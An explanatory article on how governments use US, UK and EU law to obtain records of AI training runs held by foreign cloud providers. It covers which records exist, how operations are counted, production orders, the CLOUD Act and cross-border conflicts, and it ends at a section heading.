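# How states obtain AI training records from foreign cloud providers, and what host-country law can block

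## The records a training run leaves and who holds them

Companies make large AI models through training runs. In a training run, a program processes a very large body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers as it goes. Training runs take place in data centres, on thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips. Many of the companies that train models ("developers") rent these chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of computing power or storage in its data centres.

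Governments have begun to regulate the most powerful models, and some laws identify these models by the number of operations used to train them, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition by a chip. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches a set number of operations. In a report on that threshold, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, warns that developers could declare too few operations or conceal an entire training run. Officials who suspect either need records from somebody other than the developer, and the cloud provider is the obvious source.

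The provider, the developer and the chips may each be in a different country. Suppose investigators in Canada want to find out who trained the model behind a series of cyberattacks on Canadian hospitals. The developer is a Singaporean company that rented chips in Switzerland from a US cloud provider. Canada is the requesting state and Switzerland is the host state. The United States has power over the provider because it is based there, and Singapore has a claim to protect one of its own firms. A Canadian court may well order the provider to hand over the records if it does business in Canada. If Swiss law forbids the handover, the provider cannot comply with both the order and Swiss law.

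Training records are the documents and data that a training run leaves behind, from the customer's name to the developer's code. Courts have worked out most of the rules for conflicts between foreign orders and host-country law in cases about emails, subscriber details and bank records. As of December 2026, no reported case concerns a cross-border order for training records, so how the rules apply to them is a matter of inference.

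### What the provider knows and what it only stores

Cloud providers keep records on their customers so they can send bills, spot fraud and fix broken machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts these records into categories, based on providers' privacy policies and conversations with large and small companies. The first four rows of the table follow those categories, and the last two cover the customer's files and the developer's own documents.

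| Records | Typical contents | Who has them | Can the customer disguise them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and contract | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses, times of access | Provider | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, number of machines, hours of use | Provider | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster logs | Power draw, traffic between machines | Provider | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
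| Machine logs | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Customer's files | Code, training data, settings, saved versions of the model | Provider stores them, often without being able to read them | The customer can encrypt them |
| Developer's own papers | Plans, model design, test results, efficiency measurements | Developer | The developer wrote them |

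Identity records are the weakest of these records. A customer can sign up under a false name or through a shell company, and Heim and colleagues think a well-funded customer with something to hide would call for the checks that banks run on risky clients, including identifying the person who ultimately owns the firm. Billing records are much harder to fake, because a customer that wants 30,000 chips for three months has to order and pay for them, and the provider's own systems count the chips and hours. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster (a group of machines that work together on one task), which can help show whether machines elsewhere took part.

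Providers keep records for as long as a regulation or their own business requires, so a state that orders them two years after a training run may get the invoices but not the power readings.

The customer's code, data and saved models sit on the provider's disks, but the provider may have no way to read them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all limit by policy when their staff may look at a customer's data, and all offer encryption. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys to themselves. A key the provider doesn't hold is a much larger obstacle to a foreign court than an access policy, since providers generally make an exception to their policies for legal compulsion. Confidential computing also protects data while a chip is working on it. Chips normally work on decrypted data, which the machine's operator could in principle copy, but confidential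 computing does the work in a sealed-off part of the hardware that the operator cannot look into. NVIDIA advertises its H100 chip as the first AI accelerator with the feature. Customers have to choose the stronger protections, so whether a provider can read a particular developer's files is a question of fact in each case.

Some records never reach the provider in any form. The Joint Research Centre lists what a developer should have by the time it commits chips to a run: the cluster it will use for each phase, the efficiency it expects based on smaller experiments, a minimum and maximum duration, and a timetable. The developer may keep these records in its own offices or with a different cloud company, in which case an order to the provider will not obtain them.

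### Resellers, subsidiaries and developers that own their chips

The table assumes one provider and one customer. Real arrangements are messier, and they change who can answer an order.

When a developer rents whole machines and installs its own software on them, the provider may have little detail about what happens inside. Many providers run a hypervisor on each machine, which is control software that shares the machine among customers and can observe how busy the chips are. Without one, the provider can still measure power draw and traffic between machines from outside. Heim and colleagues suggest these measurements as substitutes, but caution that power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

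When a developer rents data centre capacity through a reseller, the operator's customer list shows only the reseller's name. The reseller holds the developer's name, contract and payment details, while the operator keeps the power and network logs. An investigator needs both sets of records, possibly from two countries, and has to match them. US officials evidently saw this difficulty, since the customer-identification rule that the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 extended to foreign resellers of US providers' services.

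When a provider is part of a corporate group, the investigator has to find out which company has the records and which others can get them. A US parent may own a Swiss subsidiary that operates the building, while an Irish subsidiary signs the contracts and sends the invoices. The test in US law is whether the company that receives the order has "possession, custody or control" of the records. According to an article in Global Data Review (2019), US courts differ on how to define this, but either a legal right to get the records or the practical ability to get them can be enough. A parent whose staff can open the Swiss billing system from Seattle would presumably find it hard to deny that it controls those records.

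Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as the provider. Heim and colleagues count such owners as compute providers too, so that a firm cannot escape oversight by labelling its use internal. The records exist in these cases as well, but nobody outside the developer's own group vouches for them, which removes much of the reason for going to the provider.

A developer can also spread its training over several providers or accounts, one after another. Each provider then has accurate records of a job that looks too small to matter. Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that trains in stages still needs many chips at once.

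### The case for using the provider's records

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can determine, without opening a customer's files, what type of work the customer is doing (such as training a large model or running a finished one for users) and how much computing that work has used.

The scale of a rental is the first clue to the type of work. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network, and those who do are much more likely than others to be training something large. The length of the rental shows whether a run above a given size was possible. During a large training run, the chips also work at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to or from the internet. A later section takes up the harder question of how reliable these signs are, especially when a customer tries to hide them. Even at their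 best, they do not reveal which data the developer used or which safety tests it ran. To learn that, somebody has to see the files, or the customer has to prove it through confidential computing, which Heim and colleagues consider promising but not yet ready.

Heim and colleagues identify four roles for providers. As securers, providers protect models and data against theft. As record keepers, they collect and retain information on who used how much computing. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether its work matches what it has declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues compare providers to banks, which already identify their clients, keep records of transactions and act on suspicious ones. In many cases, they think, a provider should not share the information with the government until a warrant or some other legal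 authority requires disclosure.

Of these roles, only record keeping helps the Canadian investigators. Verification and enforcement need a provider that cooperates in advance, under a law that binds it, and the paper's case study was a US measure, Executive Order 14110 on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not explored the international legal questions in detail. Lu is wary of monitoring but thinks the US Constitution probably allows a government to require providers to report objective measures such as computing power used and training time. In Lu's view, seeking encrypted content would invite a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

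### Counting the operations

The amount of computing in a run follows from four numbers:

**operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The Joint Research Centre puts it between 20% and 60% for language models.

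A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, would need about 32,500 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. NVIDIA lists the chip's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a standard format in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which half of the model's numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Without sparsity the speed is half that, according to the University of Tübingen's guide to its computing cluster, and Lockwood's online hardware notes list it as 989.4 trillion. At 40% utilisation, one chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds).

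The number of chips needed depends heavily on utilisation. The same run takes about 65,000 chips at 20% utilisation and about 21,700 at 60%. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34%, which looks too high because the formula gives about 38,000 with their own inputs.

An investigator can take the number of chips and the time from the provider's bills, and the speed from the manufacturer. The developer measures utilisation closely, but the provider may not. Without that figure, the investigator can still calculate a ceiling by assuming 100% utilisation. A customer that rented 32,500 H100s for 90 days could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The bills do not show whether it did so in one run, trained five smaller models or left half the chips idle. Power readings narrow the range. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 32,500 of them at full load need about 23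 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. A log showing about 5 megawatts would be hard to reconcile with three months of continuous training on all of them.

Anyone drafting an order for training records should consider how much detail to request. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and the Joint Research Centre suggests that regulators accept averages (chips in use, utilisation, total running time) instead of a log for every chip.

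A second way to count the operations requires the developer's files. Multiplying the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six, gives roughly the same total. The six comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the correction. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation. Where developers have published enough to compare this method with the hardware formula, the results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Developers tend to guard the sizes of their models and training data as trade secrets. Partly for that reason, the Joint Research Centre recommends the hardware formula to regulators, who could check at least a rough version of it with cloud providers. The European Commission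 (2025) includes a hardware-based approach in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

### Making rules for conduct abroad and enforcing them there

A state's power to make rules reaches further than its power to enforce them. *Investigative Jurisdiction* (Shurson 2025) sets out this distinction for digital evidence. A state may regulate conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to that conduct, such as effects at home or a foreign company aiming its services at the state's residents. On this basis, Canada could pass a law requiring every developer with Canadian customers to keep training records, wherever the chips are.

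A state's power to enforce its laws traditionally stops at its border. The standard authority is the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which France objected to Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, which had acted on its own soil, but it also held that a state may use its power inside another state's borders only if custom or a treaty permits it. Canadian police therefore cannot enter the Swiss data centre and copy the logs unless Switzerland agrees. Canada would usually ask through mutual legal assistance, an often slow treaty procedure in which the state that receives the request gathers the evidence under its own law.

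An order to the provider avoids the need for police to search a building abroad. The police stay in Canada, the company's own staff retrieve the files, and if the company refuses, a Canadian court imposes the penalty in Canada. Belgium's Court of Cassation accepted similar reasoning after Yahoo!, a US company, refused to give a Belgian prosecutor data on its users. The court found that no Belgian official had to act abroad and that the offence of not answering took place in Belgium, where the answer was due. It also found that Yahoo! had chosen to take part in the Belgian economy and that the users' communications had taken place in Belgium.

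The host state may see it differently, since records leave its territory without its consent whether a policeman or an employee copies them. Shurson shares the dominant view that a production order, a legal order to a person or company to hand over records it controls, is an act of enforcement because it is a command backed by a penalty. Shurson proposes allowing such orders within limits, under a separate category called investigative jurisdiction. The state must have jurisdiction to prosecute the crime and jurisdiction over the provider, and it may seek only digital evidence. It must also respect other states' sovereignty and the fundamental rights of the person concerned, which can mean weighing one state's interests against another's. Woods, writing in the *Yale Law Journal* about foreign affairs law, sees fewer obstacles, arguing that no doctrine of deference to foreign sovereigns prohibits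 foreign production orders and that courts often enable them to avoid friction between states.

Training records only partly fit this scheme. The attacks on the hospitals are crimes with victims in Canada, so Canada could meet Shurson's condition about prosecution. A regulator that only wants to check whether a developer counted its operations correctly is not prosecuting anyone, so its order would fall outside Shurson's category.

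Location is the other difficulty. The argument for ignoring where data sits is that a provider scatters and copies emails among data centres for its own convenience, so the country where a message happens to be stored has little at stake. A large training run is more tied to one place. With the technology Heim and colleagues describe, the chips have to be close together in a building with enough power and cooling for all of them, and the building's power and network logs record what went on inside. Switzerland has a stronger claim to an interest in those logs than in a stray copy of an email. The developer's invoice is much more like the email, because it could be on a server anywhere.

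In practice, an order for records is only as effective as the pressure a state can put on the provider. *The Regulatory Command Asymmetry*, a Völkerrechtsblog post about Nigeria and US cloud law, attributes the gap between what the two states can obtain to economic, infrastructural and diplomatic leverage over the parent companies that hold the data. Canada can fine a provider that has offices and customers in Toronto, but a country with a small market and no local office to fine could wait a long time for the same provider to answer the same order.

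## Orders to produce records stored abroad

The United States has more power over cloud providers than most states do, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have their head offices there. Suppose the group behind the Canadian attacks also hit two hospitals in Ohio, and federal prosecutors open a case. The records they want concern a Singaporean developer's training run in Switzerland, but the provider is in Seattle, so the prosecutors can serve an order on it without leaving the country.

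US authorities' main tool is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects customers' data and sets out how the government can get it. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) explains that the Act bars providers from giving the government customer information without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless the customer agrees or a narrow exception applies, such as a threat to life. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that legal demands under the Act cover data stored abroad.

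### From the request to the handover

Under the US Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, prosecutors must meet a higher standard to get more revealing records. With a grand jury subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, they can get a fixed list of details: the customer's name and address, session times and lengths, start date, types of service, network addresses, and means of payment. For other non-content data (information about the customer and its use of the service), they need a court order, which requires a judge to find specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

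Prosecutors generally need a warrant to get content, meaning what the customer stores or sends. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a specific crime. The Act still lets prosecutors get some stored content with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the federal appeals court that covers Ohio held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for emails. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, the company insists on a warrant or its local equivalent for all content.

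No court has sorted training records into these categories. The likely result is:

| Training records | What US prosecutors would probably need | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, IP addresses, means of payment | Subpoena | None; the Act lists them |
| Invoices with chip numbers and hours | Court order | A subpoena may be enough for part of them |
| Power, network and chip-use logs | Court order | Whether logs of a shared building "pertain to" one customer |
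| Code, training data, saved models | Warrant | Whether the provider can decrypt them |
| Papers in the developer's offices | Subpoena to the developer | Whether a US court has power over the developer |

The second row matters most for counting operations. The fixed list includes the types of service used and the source of payment, but not the amount paid or the number of machines. A prosecutor could argue that "32,500 H100s" describes a type of service, but asking for a court order would be safer, and a real criminal case should easily meet the standard for one.

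A regulator that merely suspects a developer of undercounting its operations may be unable to get the court order, which requires a criminal investigation. With an administrative subpoena, it could learn who rented from the provider and when, but probably not how many chips the customer used. It would have to get the rest from the developer or rely on a separate reporting law.

Before any of this, prosecutors can ask the provider to preserve the records it has. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the prosecutors renew the request. Prosecutors don't need a judge's approval for this step, and it may be the most urgent one for power readings that a provider deletes after a few months.

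Prosecutors then serve the subpoena, order or warrant on the provider, which must produce whatever is in its possession, custody or control. The provider's staff look for the files, and no officer has to be present, even under a warrant. The provider then copies the files and hands them over in the United States. If the developer alone holds the encryption keys, prosecutors get files they cannot read, because the CLOUD Act gives them no new power to make a provider decrypt.

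Providers may tell the customer about the demand unless a judge forbids it. Microsoft's policy is to give notice where the law allows. In a criminal case against the developer, prosecutors would presumably ask for a secrecy order. Department of Justice policy generally limits these orders to a year or less.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

Before 2018 it was unclear whether a US warrant could reach a customer's files on a foreign server. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over account records kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in Dublin. It stored them there based on the country the customer had entered at sign-up, which it did not check.

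Microsoft argued that a warrant authorises a search of a place, and that a US warrant does not apply abroad. The government replied that this kind of warrant works like a subpoena. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States without any US official entering Ireland.

The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the court found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act. It concluded that the Act's main purpose was to protect customers' privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where the emails were stored.

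Other courts disagreed. In 2017 a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered Google to produce emails stored abroad, reasoning that any invasion of privacy would occur when Google disclosed them in the United States. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that the two companies also stored data differently. Google split files into pieces and kept moving them between data centres, so an email had no fixed location, while Microsoft kept a customer's emails in one region.

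Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court decided Microsoft's case. The CLOUD Act, signed on 23 March 2018, added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. That section requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are "located within or outside of the United States". On 17 April the Court found the dispute moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts. The Court therefore never decided whether the earlier law covered data stored abroad.

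In *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the Department of Justice maintains that the CLOUD Act added no investigative power and only restored the accepted reading of the law. It also cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires member states to let their authorities order anyone in their territory to hand over computer data that the person possesses or controls. The treaty makes no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists Canada, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom among the countries that claim this power, so the Canadian investigators have a similar tool at home.

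The CLOUD Act probably changed less for a provider's own business records than for its customers' files. In *Marc Rich* (1983), the same New York appeals court had enforced a grand jury subpoena to a Swiss commodities trader for documents in Switzerland. The test was whether the company controlled the documents, wherever they were. In the Microsoft case, the court found that this decision did not apply, partly because Microsoft was only storing emails that belonged to someone else. Invoices and power logs look more like the trader's documents, while a developer's code and saved models look more like the emails. For a training run, then, the Act did most to expand access to code and saved models, the files customers are most likely to encrypt.

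### Does the Act cover rented chips?

Section 2713 binds providers of an "electronic communication service", such as email, and of a "remote computing service", which means "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. This definition does not obviously exclude a cluster of AI chips, but it does not fit every case.

The "processing services" half of the definition is easier to apply. Congress had in mind businesses that sent their data over telephone lines to be processed on someone else's mainframe, and renting chips is not very different. Salgado and Litt find that the definition very closely matches the Department of Commerce's proposed 2024 rule on customer identification, which described rented infrastructure as a product that "provides processing, storage, networks" and other basic computing resources. They were arguing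 that the Act prohibits providers from reporting customers to the government without legal process, but if they are right about the match, those providers also fall under section 2713.

A developer that rents bare machines and runs its own software might object that it does the processing itself. The objection seems weak, since the provider still supplies and runs the computers. It is stronger when the developer owns the chips and rents only a building, electricity and cooling, because the landlord then sells neither storage nor processing, though it may have the best power logs.

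The phrase "to the public" is harder to interpret. In *Andersen Consulting LLP v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois read "public" as the community at large. UOP had hired Andersen, let Andersen's staff use its internal email system, and then passed some of their messages to the *Wall Street Journal*. The court ruled that the Act did not stop UOP from disclosing the messages, because the email system was for UOP's own business.

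A provider that advertises clusters to any customer who can pay is serving the public, even if one developer rents an entire building for a year. But some data centres never have a second prospective customer, because a company builds them to one developer's specifications under a contract negotiated before construction, or runs them only for other firms in its own group. On the reasoning in *Andersen*, the Act may not cover either kind, though other courts need not follow *Andersen*, which is a district court decision about email. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertainty in the Cloud*, written years before the CLOUD Act, called the statute's fit with cloud computing "especially murky", and the definitions have not changed since.

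A provider may challenge an order on the ground that it falls outside the Stored Communications Act, according to *Přehled U.S. CLOUD Act a U.S. FISA Act a zpřístupňování zákaznických dat* (2026), an overview by DIA, the Czech government's digital agency.

Winning that argument would help the provider less than it might expect. If the Act does not apply, the provider escapes section 2713 but also loses the Act's limits on disclosure. Prosecutors could serve an ordinary grand jury subpoena and rely on *Marc Rich* to get the provider's own records from Switzerland. They could also ask for the developer's files without meeting the Act's conditions, though the developer might invoke the Fourth Amendment and the provider could repeat the caretaker argument that worked for Microsoft. A private cluster might therefore have less statutory protection than a public one.

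### Which training records are content

US law defines the contents of a communication as information about its substance, purport or meaning. That definition fits letters and emails better than a log of 30,000 chips, but most training records are clearly either content or non-content. The developer's code, data and settings are content, because the developer uploaded them and they carry their own meaning. Saved versions of the model probably are too, even though nobody uploaded them, because the Stored Communications Act's rules for remote computing services also cover material that a computer creates by processing what the customer sent.

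That part of the Act applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it and has no authority to look at it for other purposes. A normal cloud contract meets this condition, but an arrangement with a cloud company that has invested in the developer and has a right to use its models may not. Prosecutors could then argue that the Act's content rules do not protect those files, leaving the developer to rely on the Constitution.

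Readings that the provider takes for its own purposes, such as power draw, network traffic and chip usage, look like non-content data. Lu compares them with the dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where the Supreme Court held that callers have no constitutional privacy right in numbers the telephone company records for its own business. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) complicates the comparison, because the Court refused to extend that reasoning to mobile phone location records, which reveal so much about a person's life. A developer could argue that second-by-second chip logs expose the design of its model. That argument seems weaker for a company's chips than for a person's movements, and a monthly total would reveal little about the design.

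Some non-content records reveal a good deal about a file. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 810 gigabytes, so an investigator who sees a file of that size in the provider's records can guess the number of parameters without opening it. The guess may be wrong, because developers often save extra numbers alongside the model that make the file several times larger. A job name that the developer typed, such as "cyber-model-final-run", is harder to classify. It appears in the provider's logs, but its only purpose is to convey meaning, so a careful prosecutor would ask for it in a warrant.

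The Singaporean developer may have less protection than an American one. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico. Courts would have to decide whether that holding extends to files copied in Switzerland and opened in Ohio. If it does, the developer would have to rely on the Act and on the provider insisting on a warrant.

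### Going to the developer instead

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) tells prosecutors to approach the business customer before the cloud provider if this is practical and will not compromise the investigation. The customer knows its files and can pick out the relevant ones, while the provider may have no tool for doing so and no key to decrypt them. Asking the customer first also gives its lawyers a chance to object before any files leave the company.

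A grand jury can subpoena a developer under US jurisdiction for its own records, including those it keeps in a rented Swiss data centre, because the developer controls them. The Stored Communications Act limits what the government may demand from providers, but it does not protect customers from subpoenas addressed to them. A subpoena to the developer also covers records that no cloud provider ever had.

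The advice to ask the customer directly changes if the customer may destroy evidence or exists mainly to commit crimes. The guidance gives the example of a small medical practice suspected of massive fraud, where there may be no trustworthy person to approach. The same exception applies to a developer that prosecutors suspect of building a model for attacks on hospitals. If a developer has merely miscounted its operations, asking it directly is better, and sending the provider a preservation request first would make it risky for the developer to delete anything.

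Prosecutors may also have no power over the developer. If the Singaporean company has no office, customers or assets in the United States, a US court could not easily make it obey. The provider is then the only realistic target, because it is in Seattle and the court can punish it for disobeying.

### Foreign providers

If the developer had rented from a Swiss provider, the prosecutors would need to establish that a US court has power over the provider (personal jurisdiction). The CLOUD Act did not relax this requirement. According to the Department of Justice, jurisdiction depends on the nature, quantity and quality of the provider's contacts with the United States. A court will look at whether the provider aimed its business there, for instance by advertising to Americans, signing them up online and serving them.

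A foreign provider's US branch is part of the same company, so prosecutors can serve papers on the branch and seize its assets if the company refuses to comply. But having a branch does not automatically give prosecutors access to all the company's records. In *Gucci America v. Weixing Li* (2014), a civil case about counterfeit handbags, the federal appeals court in New York held that Bank of China's branches in the city did not give the court power over the bank for all purposes, since the bank was based in China. The lower court had to consider whether the bank's New York business was connected closely enough to the records sought. A Swiss provider with a sales branch in Chicago could make the same argument about records on a computing cluster that the branch had nothing to do with.

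Prosecutors can easily serve a US subsidiary, but it is a separate company and has to produce only the records it controls. If its engineers in Texas help to run the Swiss cluster and can open its logs, the subsidiary probably controls those logs. If it only sells subscriptions to American customers, it probably does not, and prosecutors have to establish jurisdiction over the Swiss parent. For a US parent with a Swiss subsidiary, the Department of Justice says only that control depends on the facts.

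US jurisdiction is least certain over a provider with US customers but no US office. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* warns that offering services over the internet in the United States may be enough to establish it. Microsoft has a commercial reason to say so, since European rivals advertise their independence from US law, but the Department of Justice's test supports the same conclusion for a provider with substantial American business. Prosecutors would have a weak case against a provider with only a handful of American customers who found its website on their own. An order would also be hard to enforce, because a US court could fine the company but might find nothing to collect. Canadian prosecutors have already tried an order of this kind against the French company OVHcloud, in a case that the section on conflicting laws describes.

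A provider can also design its business so that a US order reaches fewer of its records. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* describes "data trusts", in which a company outside the United States runs the cloud as a trustee for an American provider and controls access to the data. The American provider can then truthfully say that it does not control the files. For a training run, the arrangement would also have to cover the invoices and logs, but a parent company that bills customers worldwide from one system would still have the invoices.

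### British and European orders

The United Kingdom has a separate order for records abroad, under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019. A judge can make one during an investigation into a serious crime if the data is likely to be of substantial value and disclosure is in the public interest. The company normally has seven days to comply. The order applies only to companies based or operating in a country with which the UK has made a suitable agreement, in practice the United States. British police could use it to seek records of the Swiss run from the Seattle provider, but not from a purely Swiss provider.

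Without such an agreement, British powers may not reach as far as American ones. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a Serious Fraud Office notice seeking documents held abroad by the American parent of KBR, a US engineering group with British subsidiaries. The Court held that Parliament had not given the office power to compel a foreign company that, like the parent, had no place of business in the UK.

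Under the European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can approve orders for subscriber data, but orders for content and most traffic data need a judge's approval and are generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

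The Regulation covers providers that offer services in the EU and have a substantial connection to it, such as an establishment, a significant number of users, or business aimed at a member state. Switzerland is not an EU member, but a Swiss provider that sells to German and French companies must appoint a representative in the EU to receive orders. A Swiss provider with only Swiss customers is outside the Regulation.

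For AI chip rental, the definition of a covered service is a bigger obstacle. Apart from communication and internet naming services, the Regulation covers services that store or process users' data only if storage is a "defining component" of the service provided to the user. The US definition covers "storage *or* processing", so processing alone is enough. A customer that rents 30,000 chips for three months is paying for computation, and the disks that come with them are incidental, so a provider could plausibly argue that the Regulation doesn't cover chip rental.

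An investigator could reasonably reply that an order could at least cover the storage account, including who opened it and how it was paid for. Large training runs need a great deal of storage for data and saved models, and providers often sell it as a separate service with its own charges. Storage is plainly a defining component of that service. It is less clear that the order could also cover chip-hours and power logs, which belong to the computing service. A court might treat the two as one service, especially if the provider sold them under one contract. The Regulation has applied for less than four months, so the question remains open.

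Like the Department of Justice, the Regulation directs investigators to the business customer first, so an order should go to the company that decides how the data is used. Investigators can go to the provider that stores or processes the data if they cannot identify that company or if contacting it might harm the investigation. This exception would usually apply when investigators are trying to find out who the developer is.

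### How often governments demand business data

Providers' own reports suggest that governments seldom ask for data about business customers, and that cross-border disclosures are rarer still. Microsoft counts any organisation with an Azure cloud subscription as an enterprise customer, which would include a developer that rents Microsoft's chips. In the second half of 2025 it received 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumers and 190 about enterprises. It had to provide content in 45 of the enterprise cases and non-content data in another 49.

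In the same six months, Microsoft gave US authorities content that three non-US enterprise customers, one of them in the EU or a closely associated country, had stored outside the United States. Microsoft reported disclosing such content for one non-US enterprise customer in the first half of 2024 and for five in each of the next two half-years, which brings the two-year total to 14 customers. Over the same two years, it received 697 requests from all governments concerning enterprise customers.

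None of the disclosures in late 2025 involved the content of an organisation's Azure account. One disclosure in the first half of the year did. It covered files that a hacker had put in a customer's account, and the customer agreed to the release. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* reports that, since the company began counting in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States.

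British demands on US providers are more common. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received between 500 and 999 orders for content under the UK's agreement with the United States. UK law allows it to publish only ranges, and the figures are not limited to business customers.

Microsoft takes these numbers as evidence that people overstate the risk. It calculates that 0.008% of all the demands it has received since the CLOUD Act led it to disclose foreign enterprise content to US authorities. It adds that prosecutors need a judge's approval to obtain content and that providers can challenge demands in court if they conflict with foreign law. The Department of Justice also denies using the Act to take foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American ones, which is presumably what a foreign developer would fear most.

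The opposing view is that the problem is structural, because a US court can order a provider to produce the records whether or not it has done so before, and past restraint does not protect foreign customers. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* predicted in 2018 that customers abroad would respond by moving to clouds where non-US law has more weight. Microsoft partly concedes the point in its document, saying that avoiding US law entirely would mean using only companies with no ties to the US economy.

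Both sides can be right. The low counts are good evidence that an ordinary Swiss manufacturer has little to worry about, but poor evidence about a training run linked to attacks on hospitals, because prosecutors would use the power in just such rare and serious cases. Most past requests also concerned email and office accounts, so the absence of Azure content may mean that investigators had little reason to look there.

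The published counts also omit the most important training records. Microsoft's and AWS's cross-border figures cover only content. If Microsoft gave US prosecutors a Swiss cluster's invoices and power logs, it would count the case among its non-content disclosures, which it does not break down by data location. Orders from US intelligence agencies are in a separate report. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* counts a cloud customer as an enterprise only if it pays by offline invoice, so it would not count a developer that spreads a training run over several accounts and pays by card.

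## Orders to monitor a customer or to build in access

A production order collects what a provider already has. If investigators learn of a training run while it is still going, they may also want a live view of the cluster, logs that the provider doesn't normally keep, or a way into encrypted files. All of these require the provider to do new work, and different laws govern them.

### Why the CLOUD Act does not require live monitoring

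Section 2713 of the CLOUD Act obliges providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" data, which they can only do with data that exists. A preservation request likewise does not require a provider to start detailed chip logging. Prosecutors could come close to live monitoring by serving a new order every few weeks for the accumulated logs, but they would get only the logs the provider chooses to keep.

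US law has separate statutes for surveillance as it happens:

| What investigators want | Likely order in a US criminal case | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Content of traffic to and from the cluster | Wiretap order, up to 30 days | Probable cause of a listed crime, and no adequate alternative |
| Source and destination of that traffic | Pen register order, up to 60 days | A prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant |
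| Live power and chip readings, or new logs of them | No specific statute; perhaps an All Writs Act order | An existing order or warrant to support, and a reasonable burden |

Computer fraud is on the wiretap list, so the hospital attacks would qualify. The cluster's location is a bigger problem, because US courts have held that the Wiretap Act does not apply to interceptions abroad, and a pen register order is valid only within the United States. Prosecutors might argue that the interception happens in Seattle if the provider reroutes the traffic there.

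The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their existing orders effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to make a phone company help install a pen register, partly because the help cost the company little. Hourly power readings would also cost a cloud provider little. It is less settled whether the Act can require a company to create a way around encryption. In 2016, at the FBI's request, a federal magistrate judge used the Act to order Apple to break the security of an iPhone after the San Bernardino attack. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) recounts the case. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so no appeals court decided whether the Act allows such an order.

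A 1994 US statute requires telephone carriers to build wiretap capability into their networks, but it exempts "information services", which probably include cloud computing. US authorities therefore have no general power, outside intelligence work, to make a cloud provider build in access.

### Section 702 directives

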